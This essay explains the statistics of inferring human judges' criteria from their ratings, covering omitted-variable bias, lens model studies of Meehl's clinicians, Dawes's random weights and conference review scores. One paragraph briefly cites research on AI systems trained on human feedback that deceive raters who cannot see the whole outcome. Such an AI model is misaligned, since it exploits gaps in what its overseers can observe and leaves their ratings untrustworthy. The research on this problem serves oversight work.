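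The two graders' scores diverge once students find out what the model rewards, even though the human grader's criteria stay the same. If everyone pads their essays by one standard deviation, the correlation stays at 0.6 but the model scores every essay 0.6 of a standard deviation too high. If the amount of padding varies at random with a standard deviation of 2, the variance of length rises from 1 to 5 and the correlation falls to 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.27. If the least accurate writers pad the most, the correlation can turn negative.

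Testing the model on a random fifth of the original essays would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had padded those. A standard remedy for changed data is to give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, which here are the long essays. That doesn't work either, because the relationship between length and accuracy has changed.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) analyses this problem for models that read whole texts. Such a model can lack information from outside the text, such as who labelled it, or lose information from the text when converting it into numbers. Either can make estimates of its performance on new data too optimistic. The paper derives a worst-case figure for that performance, which gets worse the more the omitted variables explain and the more their distribution shifts.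 Someone who has a few ratings of the new cases can also calculate how strong the omitted variables would have to be to account for the model's actual performance, which makes a fall in agreement on new material a rough measure of what the model was missing.

A more flexible model doesn't remove the bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that a similar formula holds when machine learning replaces the weighted sum, and uses it to put an upper limit on the size of the bias.

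### Noise, missing information or the wrong formula

Suppose a judge rates a set of cases twice and 85 percent of the variation recurs. A weighted sum of the cues explains 60 percent of the variation in single ratings. Then 15 percent is noise, and the other 25 percent is systematic variation that the model fails to capture. Consider two judges who would both produce these figures, with a single cue x that follows a normal distribution:

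Judge A: y = √0.60 · x + √0.25 · z + √0.15 · ε

Judge B: y = √0.60 · x + √0.25 · (x² − 1)/√2 + √0.15 · ε

Judge A uses the cue, x, and hidden information, z, that is unrelated to it. Judge B uses only the cue but gives extra credit at both extremes through the term (x² − 1)/√2. This term has a variance of 1 and no correlation with x, so a straight line explains 60 percent of the variance in either judge's ratings. Improving the model of Judge A requires finding out what z is, while the model of Judge B needs only a better formula for x.

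With one cue, a plot of the ratings would show Judge B's curve. With dozens of cues, or with whole texts, the curve is much harder to see. If a more flexible model does no better than a simple one, the inputs may be missing information the judge used, or there may be too little data for the flexible model to learn from.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, offer a way to separate the two when the data contain many cases for every combination of cues. They calculate the best prediction for each combination, such as its average rating, and put the results in a table. With enough data, no other model that uses the same cues can beat this table. They then define a model's completeness as

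(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_table)

where each E is an average prediction error and the naive rule ignores the cues. If the ratings have a variance of 1, the naive error for both judges is 1 and the model's error is 0.40. The table's error is also 0.40 for Judge A, so the model is 100 percent complete. For Judge B the table's error is 0.15, and the model is 0.60/0.85 ≈ 71 percent complete.

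They applied this measure to several theories of human behaviour. Cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles, was 95 percent complete even though its prediction errors were large, so a better formula with the same inputs could reduce those errors very little. The best model they used to predict how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete.

The error that remains in the table still mixes noise with hidden information, and separating those takes repeat ratings. Repeat ratings of one case differ only through noise, while ratings of different cases with identical cues differ through noise and hidden information together. Subtracting one variance from the other gives the share due to hidden information, which is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for Judge A and zero for Judge B. (If the hidden information itself changes between occasions, as with the essay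 that the grader happened to read just before, it will look like noise.)

The table can be built for sequences of a few coin flips but not for essays, since no two essays are the same. For texts, the best available model's score is only a lower bound on what is achievable. Completeness also depends on which cases are selected. High completeness means little if the formula is so flexible that it would have fitted almost any judge. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests for this flexibility by measuring how closely the same formula can fit artificial data.

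### Beliefs and values

Even if nothing is hidden or noisy and the model reproduces every decision exactly, it may be unclear whether the judge acted on a belief about the facts or on a preference.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a model of hiring. An employer sees a candidate's test score and has a belief about the average ability of the candidate's group. With one set of the paper's example values, the employer estimates ability as 0.8 times the score plus 0.2 times the believed group average, and hires anyone whose estimate reaches a bar. For group M, the employer believes the average is 5 and sets the bar at 6, so a candidate needs a score of 6.25. The table shows three employers who all require 6.75 from group F.

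| Employer | Believed average of group F | Bar for group F | Score needed on one test | Average needed on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 | 6.49 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 6.79 |

Employer 1 holds both groups to the same standard but thinks that group F is less able. Employer 2 thinks the groups are equally able but demands more of group F. Employer 3 thinks that group F is more able but sets it a standard so high that its members are still at a disadvantage. As long as each candidate takes a single test, all three employers make the same decision about every candidate.

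Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. This can show that an applicant's group affects the decision, but it can't distinguish between the three employers. Comparing the decisions with how well people in each group actually perform can distinguish between them only if the employers' beliefs are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination and found that only seven tested whether such beliefs were accurate.

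The problem is far worse without any assumptions about how people reason. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observations can't help, because the proof holds even if the observer can already predict every action.

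Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would favour contrived planners like this one over realistic ones. Once the behaviour is known, adding that the person has no goals, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do, takes hardly any further description. A realistic account has to specify each of the person's biases and its size, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity can't even rule out the reverse of the truth, because someone who pursues a goal well is about as easy to describe as someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that realistic accounts are always more complex, because Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for it but no proof, and how simple something is depends partly on the language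 used to describe it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less strange example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even if we watched what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, we could infer her motive only by already assuming a lot about how people pursue their goals. They call these normative assumptions, and think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's motives.

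Decision theorists have long known a version of this problem. Someone may bet on rain because they think it is likely, or because money is worth more to them when it rains. Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory, wrote that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that living with it is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the bets, but not for an investor who wants to know what a property expert believes about future prices.

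### Assumptions that separate them

Most replies to Armstrong and Mindermann accept the theorem and look for assumptions weak enough to believe. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out that the person has the opposite of their apparent goals and pursues them badly, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. Learning the bias from data could beat assuming the wrong bias, but errors in the neural network used to imitate planning outweighed the gain, so the assumptions may be sound but weren't yet useful in these experiments.

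Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly. They will prefer a clip in which it heads left if they think it will leave on the left and reappear on the right, but not if they think the left side is a dead end. A model fitted on the assumption that the person's beliefs are correct may assign reward to the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions, one for the reward within a clip and one for how promising the robot's final position seems to the person. They prove that the first function matches the person's goals even if the beliefs are false, as long as some reward function can express those goals and the person compares clips by what they expect to happen afterwards.

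Economists more often assume that certain cues affect only beliefs. A defendant's record of missed court dates, for instance, may change a judge's forecast of whether the defendant will return, but not how much the judge minds a failure to return. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that some such restriction is necessary. Without it, accurate beliefs and some set of preferences can explain any pattern of decisions. The paper's method also needs limits on unobserved outcomes, such as what detained defendants would have done if released.

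Knowing the judge's beliefs is not always enough to recover their criteria. Suppose a judge can't tell sound work from faulty work that looks the same, and believes the two are equally likely. The judge's rating of such work reveals only the average of the two values. A judge who values sound work at 10 and faulty work at 0 would give it a 5, and so would a judge with the opposite values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which is about training AI systems on human feedback, has an example of this kind in which the ratings are compatible with ranking the worst action as the best. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), works out when a known model of the judge's beliefs removes the ambiguity.

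Often the practical solution is to collect something other than decisions. The last column of the table shows what happens if each candidate takes four equally informative tests instead of one. The employers rely less on their beliefs about the group, and the requirement for group M falls to 6.06. Employer 1 now treats the two groups almost equally, while Employer 3 discriminates more than before. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers read workers' profiles and offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although both groups did equally well at the task. When the researchers asked about their beliefs, the participants said that Americans did much worse, and this belief explained most of the gap. An analysis that assumed accurate beliefs would have made the gap look like a dislike of Americans. After learning the true averages, the participants changed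 their offers in the direction expected if they had been mistaken.

### When a contextual variable helps

Adding inputs that describe the circumstances of a judgement may reduce hidden information, depending on how each new variable is connected to the judgement. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) sets out the possible cases for estimating the effect of one variable on another, and its rules also apply to the effect of a cue on a rating.

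The case for adding a variable is clearest when the judge had that information and it is correlated with a cue. For example, adding accuracy to the model of the accuracy-minded grader lowers the weight on length from 0.6 to 0. If the judge had the information but it is unrelated to the cues, like the web page that Morabito and colleagues assigned to their chatbot users, adding it doesn't change the expected weights. It does make the estimated weights more precise, because it explains some of the variation that would otherwise count as noise.

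Including a consequence of the judgement as an input can improve agreement while distorting the weights. Suppose a judge's rating is y = x + e, where the cue x and the hidden remainder e each have a variance of 1. The judge then writes a comment whose warmth is c = y + u, where u is unrelated to the rest and also has a variance of 1. A model that uses only x gives it the correct weight of 1 and explains 50 percent of the variation. With the comment added, the best prediction is 0.5x + 0.5c, which explains 75 percent. The correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.87, but the weight on x falls to half its true value. Someone selecting inputs to improve agreement would keep the comment. The resulting model also couldn't replace the judge, because a new case has no comment until the judge has rated it.

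Whether to control for a variable that lies between a feature and the rating depends on which effect is being estimated. A grader might first judge how well organised an essay is and then settle on an overall score. Adding the organisation score to the model would hide any effect that paragraph breaks have through organisation. This would be misleading if the aim is to estimate their whole effect, though it is fine if only their other effects are of interest.

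Even a variable that comes before the judgement can mislead if the judge never saw it. Suppose that hard-working students write longer essays, and that both hard work and a good reputation among teachers help students get into an advanced class. The grader knows the students' reputations and is swayed by them, but doesn't know who is in the class. Within the class, students who work less hard will tend to have better reputations, because students with neither advantage are less likely to get in. A model that includes class membership will therefore overstate how well short essays do, even if length and reputation are unrelated among students as a whole. Checking whether the judge had each piece of information when rating rules out both class membership and the comment.

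### Narrowing the possibilities

The most effective step is to vary the cues independently. If argument and vocabulary are uncorrelated, the model that adds them agrees with the first grader at only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, down from 0.95, and its mistake becomes obvious. Random variation also removes omitted-variable bias, because a randomly assigned cue can't be correlated with anything hidden. A researcher could pad randomly chosen essays and see whether the scores rise, without guessing what else the grader attends to. Changing only one thing is difficult, though, since padding may also make an essay duller. And as with the fictitious job applications, the result shows that a cue matters but not why.

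Where nobody can run such an experiment, one can still calculate how strong an unseen variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the linear case, the formula that Chernozhukov and colleagues derive limits the bias in a cue's weight to

|b − β| ≤ √[R²ᵧ · R²ₓ / (1 − R²ₓ)] · S

The hidden variable accounts for a share R²ᵧ of the variation in the ratings that the model leaves unexplained, and a share R²ₓ of the variation in the cue that the other cues leave unexplained. S is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the ratings divided by that of the unexplained part of the cue.

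Someone who knows only that length has a weight of 0.6 can apply the formula to the accuracy-minded grader. The model leaves a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 unexplained, and there are no other cues, so S is 0.8. For the true weight to be zero, the square root must be at least 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Even if the hidden variable explains everything left in the ratings, it must then account for at least 36 percent of the variation in length. Accuracy accounts for exactly 36 percent, since 0.6² = 0.36.

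A common summary is the robustness value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) explains it as the minimum strength a hidden variable would need to overturn a result when the same limit applies to both shares. Ignoring sampling error, it is 52 percent here, so a hidden variable that explains less than 52 percent of both the remaining variation in ratings and the variation in essay length can't account for the whole weight on length. If that weight were 0.1, the robustness value would be about 10 percent.

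To decide whether a hidden variable that strong is plausible, researchers usually compare it with the variables they have measured. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives an example in which an estimated effect would survive a hidden variable twice as strong as a person's sex, but also says that using such background knowledge well remains an open problem. The comparison is especially doubtful for human judges. If the recorded cues for an essay are its length and its spelling errors, a grader who reads the whole essay may well be using something that affects the grade many times more than either.

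## Psychologists reading personality-test profiles

In the mid-1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists, 13 staff and 16 trainees, to read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rate each patient from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Eight scores measured how closely the patient's answers resembled those of people with a particular disorder, and three were checks on how the patient had approached the test. The hospital had diagnosed every patient with either psychosis, meaning they had lost contact with reality, or neurosis, meaning they were disturbed but had not lost contact with reality.

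These data are close to ideal for recovering a judge's criteria. The clinicians never met the patients and rated them from the same 11 numbers that a model would later receive. They knew that the patients were men under psychiatric care, but not how many were psychotic. Almost the only information hidden from the model was the clinician's own state, such as tiredness or memory of the last profile.

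Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a linear regression to predict each clinician's ratings from the test scores. The typical model's predictions correlated about 0.77 with the ratings, so a weighted sum of the scores explained about 59 percent of their variation. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the hospital diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. The models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians, even though Goldberg fitted them without using the diagnoses.

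### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained this with the lens model equation, which Hammond and two colleagues published in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form. The equation's terms are all correlations, and it requires two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome (here the diagnosis) and the other the judge's ratings.

| Term | Correlation between | Typical clinician |
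|---|---|---|
| rₐ | the ratings and the outcome | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts it | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | the ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them | 0.77 |
| G | the two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| C | what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The equation is

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The derivation starts by putting the ratings and the outcome in standard units, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Regression splits each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those cues. The covariance of the ratings and the outcome is therefore the covariance of the two weighted sums plus the covariance of the two remainders. Each of these is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The weighted sums have a correlation of G and standard deviations of Rₑ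 and Rₛ, which gives the first term of the equation. The remainders have a correlation of C and standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²), which gives the second.

For the typical clinician, the first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.24 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.05. They add up to 0.29 instead of 0.28 because the figures are rounded averages over 29 people.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, note that C can differ from zero because the judge used a cue that the researcher left out, or because the judge used the recorded cues in a nonlinear way. Meehl's clinicians had only the recorded cues to the patient's condition, so a positive C is evidence that they got something right that a weighted sum misses.

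### When a model beats its judge

A model of the judge keeps the judge's weighted sum and throws the remainder away. The covariance of that sum with the outcome is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, gives the model's correlation with the outcome:

rₘ = G·Rₑ

Subtracting the judge's correlation gives the model's advantage:

rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy judges lose by departing from their own weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy they gain when those departures are informative. Here the loss is 0.31 × 0.23 ≈ 0.072 and the gain is about 0.045, which offsets more than half of the loss but leaves the model more accurate by about 0.03. If C had been above about 0.13 instead of 0.08, the clinicians would have been more accurate than the model.

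The model did better than the clinician in 25 of 29 cases. Goldberg had fitted those models to the same profiles he used to compare them with the clinicians, so he also fitted models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest. These models still did better than the clinicians in 72 percent of the comparisons.

The result varied between the hospitals and clinics that supplied the profiles. In a group of 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians. In another group, of 181, the typical clinician reached 0.20 and the typical model 0.13. The clinicians' weighted sums were a poor match for the best one there (G was 0.24), but their departures from those sums were unusually informative (C was 0.19). The staff who diagnosed those 181 patients hadn't seen the MMPI results. The staff who diagnosed the 200 had, so the outcome in that group was partly another clinician's reading of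 the same test.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. This composite correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical clinician or the typical model, while a model of the composite reached only 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the ratings, along with individual clinicians' habits, so Rₛ rose from 0.77 to 0.89 and the loss from inconsistency fell to about 0.036. The part of the ratings that the weighted sum didn't capture was now mostly shared among the clinicians, and it was more informative, with C up from 0.08 to 0.13. It added about 0.052 to the composite's correlation, more than inconsistency took away. A model of the composite discards this useful information and removes little noise in return, because averaging has already removed much of it.

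The composite takes a lot of clinicians' time, since every clinician has to rate every patient. Goldberg suggested using a model of the composite when experts' time is short, because the model's 0.33 is still better than the typical clinician's 0.28.

### Equal and random weights

The usual explanation for why the models outperform clinicians is that they apply a clinician's sound policy more consistently. If this is right, the fitted weights are a record of what the clinician knows. Dawes published this explanation in 1971, but in his 1972 paper he quoted it and said he had been wrong.

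The success of random weights with the right signs changed his mind. For each data set, a research assistant had built 10,000 such weighted sums, drawing the sizes of the weights from a normal distribution. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the outcome that Dawes reported in 1979.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
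|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the clinicians' own weights and clearly better than the weights of the judges in the third and fourth rows. Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time. Dawes's explanation was that accuracy changes little when the weights differ from the best ones, as long as their signs are right. Suppose the correct weights on four uncorrelated cues are 2, 1, −2 and −1, and someone uses 1, 2, −1 and −2 instead. The more important cues then get half the weight of the less important ones, but the weighted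 sum still correlates 0.80 with the correct one.

A model can therefore outperform the clinician it was built to imitate without having captured the clinician's criteria. The comparison shows, at most, that the clinicians knew in which direction each scale predicts the outcome. More recently, Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that consistently applied random weights reliably outperformed experts' hiring judgements in three datasets with 847 people in total.

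Dawes's test, however, compares the random weights with the diagnoses, not with the clinicians' ratings, so it doesn't show that random weights would imitate a particular clinician as well as fitted weights do. With 861 ratings per clinician and only 11 scales, the regression probably estimates the best weighted sum for each clinician fairly precisely, but that precision doesn't show whether the clinician was using a weighted sum.

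Weights also mattered for predicting the diagnoses themselves. The best weights reached 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Much of that difference came from choosing the right scales. Goldberg's earlier formula, which adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and ignores the remaining six, reached 0.44.

### Lens model studies of other judges

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Most of the tasks were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues and with practice trials. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) included only studies in which the judges got no feedback, because professionals seldom get any. It found 31 such studies. The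 table shows the averages from both meta-analyses beside Goldberg's figures.

| | Judge (rₐ) | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Model of judge (G·Rₑ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, typical clinician | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Goldberg, composite | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | not used | 0.46 |

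Rₛ is close to 0.8 in both meta-analyses, so Meehl's clinicians were about as predictable as other judges. They were much less accurate than the average judge in either meta-analysis, mainly because the MMPI scores predicted the diagnoses so poorly. (Kaufmann and colleagues also give higher figures, corrected for measurement error and similar problems.)

The model's average advantage is 0.09 in the first meta-analysis and 0.07 in the second, but individual studies differ widely. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a study in which models of 98 graduate students beat the students by 0.17 at forecasting other students' grades. In another listed study, by Grebstein, people estimated intelligence from Rorschach inkblot scores and beat their models by 0.14 to 0.19. Each judge in Grebstein's study rated only 30 profiles with ten cues, which is very little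 data for estimating ten weights.

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for C also suggest how unusual Meehl's data were. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out, for example from a video or an interview. Karelaia and Hogarth think that judges who worked out the values were using information the researchers had not recorded. C also averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so a model fitted to experts at work may omit more of what they do than a model fitted to students in a laboratory.

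Both meta-analyses call Rₛ "consistency", although even a perfectly consistent judge has an Rₛ below 1 if their rule is not a weighted sum.

### Weighted sums or patterns

Meehl had chosen this task because MMPI users believed that profiles had to be read as patterns, with the meaning of one score depending on the others. Psychologists call a rule that works this way configural. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) reports that Meehl expected a weighted sum to beat beginners, but expected skilled clinicians to gain more from patterns than they lost through inconsistency. Goldberg's results were disappointing, because no clinician beat their model by much and weighted sums predicted the ratings well.

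The second result is weaker evidence against patterns than it appears. Take a clinician who looks at two scales, X and Y, and rates the patient purely on whichever is higher. This is plainly configural, because a scale counts for everything when it is the higher one and for nothing otherwise. But the rule can be written as

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

and the first half is a weighted sum. If the scales are in standard units, follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, X + Y has a correlation of 0.86 with the clinician's ratings. If they correlate at 0.63, as the paranoia and schizophrenia scales did among Meehl's patients, it rises to 0.96. The regression would report that the clinician gives the two scales equal weight, and would explain 92 percent of the variation in the ratings while missing the rule entirely.

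Dawes gave a general reason for this in 1972. A weighted sum is a good approximation to almost any rule that is *conditionally monotone*, meaning that a higher value on a cue always moves the result in the same direction, whatever the values of the other cues. He and his colleague Len Rorer confirmed this in computer simulations. For example, experimenters gave each ellipse in the earlier table a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term in this formula is a product, but the simple sum i + j + k still had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Most sensible ways of reading an MMPI profile are probably conditionally monotone, so a good linear fit was to be expected whether or not the clinicians used patterns.

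The evidence therefore has to come from the variation that the weighted sum doesn't explain. Goldberg's composite judge provides some, although he didn't use it this way. A weighted sum leaves about 41 percent of the variation in a typical clinician's ratings unexplained. If all of that were noise, independent from one clinician to the next, averaging 29 clinicians would reduce it to a few percent. But the composite's Rₛ of 0.89 means that 21 percent was still unexplained, so the clinicians must have been departing from weighted sums in similar ways. Some of this may come from the rating procedure. Meehl had them fit their ratings to a bell-shaped distribution, separately for each hospital's or clinic's patients, which can make everyone's ratings depart from a weighted sum in the same way. Within the group of 200 patients, the unexplained share was 12 percent, still too much for independent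 noise. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (2001) uses the same idea in a method for estimating the nonlinearity that a community of judges shares.

Identifying the shared pattern took much longer. Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI. Only one was significantly related to the part of the diagnosis that a weighted sum missed, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach instead looked for patterns in the clinicians' ratings. He added one cue to each clinician's regression, the scatter of the profile, which measures how far its scores lie from their average. In the two-scale example, scatter is proportional to |X − Y|, the term that the weighted sum lacks.

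Of the 29 clinicians, 25 gave significantly higher ratings to profiles with more scatter, as would be expected if the most pathological scores counted for more than the others. The four exceptions were all trainees, and the effect was about 50% larger among the staff psychologists (0.162) than among the trainees (0.105). Experience had apparently taught the clinicians to attend more to signs of severe illness. Comparing only the two groups' ordinary weights would have missed this, because those weights hardly differed. The staff psychologists were no more accurate than the trainees, though, as both groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.28 with the diagnoses.

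Ganzach's models explained 58 percent of the variation in the ratings on average, and scatter accounted for only about 1 percentage point of that. This is too little to matter for predicting the ratings, but the size of the improvement is a poor guide to the clinicians' criteria. Even if a clinician looked only at the higher of two scales, scatter would explain just 8 percent of the variation in the ratings.

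The patterns also had some validity. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, calculated scatter separately for the scales associated with psychosis and those associated with neurosis. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a single very high score could mean more than two moderate ones. He fitted a model to a second set of about 400 patients and tested it on Meehl's 861. Adding the two scatters to Goldberg's five scales raised the correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46. When he exchanged the two sets, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The relationship also held for patients whose diagnosticians hadn't seen the MMPI, so it wasn't just one group of clinicians agreeing with another. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter on the psychotic scales tended to have a higher C, with a correlation of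 0.57 across the 29. The clinicians seem to have been partly right about patterns, though the benefit was small and their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more.

Scatter still doesn't settle what they were doing. For n scores with an average of X̄,

Σ(Xₖ − X̄)² = ΣXₖ² − nX̄²

so among profiles with the same average, those with more scatter are simply those with a larger sum of squares. A clinician who took each scale separately, but treated a rise from 80 to 90 as more serious than one from 60 to 70, would also seem to respond to scatter. Ganzach considers this explanation and prefers the configural one because it is simpler to assume that people read a scale the same way in every task. That is a reasonable preference but not much of a test.

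Invented profiles could help show whether a clinician reads each scale separately or goes by the highest score. Suppose a clinician rates several profiles twice, first with one scale at 70 and then with it at 80, while a second scale stays at 50 in some profiles and at 90 in the rest. A clinician who reads each scale separately will raise the rating by the same amount in both groups, while one who goes by the highest score will raise it only where the second scale is at 50.

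## Conference reviewers who score papers on several criteria

Meehl's clinicians gave each profile only one rating, but reviewers for scientific conferences usually give each paper several scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, asks each reviewer to score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and to give it an overall rating, which in 2026 could be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A model of these reviewers only has to learn how to predict the overall rating from the three scores, so it doesn't need the paper's text.

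Reviewers' criteria may be harder to recover than they seem, even though the review form names them. The three scores are themselves judgements by the same person about the same paper, and the reviewer may have already decided on the overall rating when filling them in.

### Commensuration bias

Some reviewers care most about novelty and others about extensive experiments, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. The philosopher Carole Lee uses the term "commensuration bias" for such differences in how reviewers weight the criteria.

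The organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, tried to make reviewers combine eight criteria in the same way. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) points out that reviewers following this rule would strongly accept a clearly written paper that was below average in every other way. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

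Noothigattu and his co-authors proposed learning the rule from the reviews instead. Their method fits one mapping from criterion scores to overall ratings for the whole community, then replaces each reviewer's overall rating with the one the mapping gives for that reviewer's criterion scores. The choice of loss matters because reviewers might try to influence the result. Suppose one reviewer wants a paper to get 1 and another wants it to get 0. If both report those scores, minimising squared error gives the paper 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise that to 1 by reporting 2.

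Noothigattu and his co-authors prove that, within a broad family of losses, only the sum of absolute errors removes this incentive while also keeping any rating on which all the reviewers agree and never putting a paper below one with worse ratings. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criterion scores. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) study how some of these conditions conflict with capturing what most reviewers agree on.

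On 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another artificial intelligence conference, the learned mapping's ratings differed from the reviewers' by 0.47 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Accepting the papers the mapping ranked highest would have kept 79.2 percent of the 649 papers the conference accepted and replaced about 135.

### A single assumption

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, want to describe how reviewers combine criteria rather than give each reviewer a fair vote. They assume only that raising one criterion score, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall rating. Functions with this property are called *isotonic*. An isotonic rule can include a threshold, a veto for any very low score, or a criterion that counts only when another is high. A weighted sum allows none of these. Researchers usually assume a weighted sum anyway, although Kitch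 and Shah cite interviews about kidney allocation in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules.

Except for the direction of each cue, these are the rules Dawes called conditionally monotone. He argued that a weighted sum approximates almost any of them well. But Kitch and Shah prove that a weighted sum can do about as badly as guessing, "up to a constant factor".

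### What the wrong formula costs

The proof uses orderings that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Suppose a reviewer prefers a paper with 1 for soundness and 2 for contribution to one with 2 for soundness and 1 for contribution. A weighted sum can match this only by giving contribution the larger weight, and it must then prefer a paper with 2 and 3 to one with 3 and 2. A reviewer who cares more about contribution in weak papers and more about soundness in strong ones would prefer the paper with 3 and 2. Some more flexible models transform each score, multiply scores together and transform the result. Kitch and Shah find longer chains of preferences that even these models can't reproduce. They build a rule containing so many of these chains that the best such model has a squared error above some fixed constant, however many criteria there are and however much data the researcher collects.

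The constant in the proof is about 1/18,000, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The true worst case may be much larger, but the proof guarantees only this much error, so it doesn't contradict Dawes. A similar theorem concerns rankings. For additive models, which transform each score, add up the results and may transform the total, the guaranteed error is only a little over 1 percent of pairs put in the wrong order.

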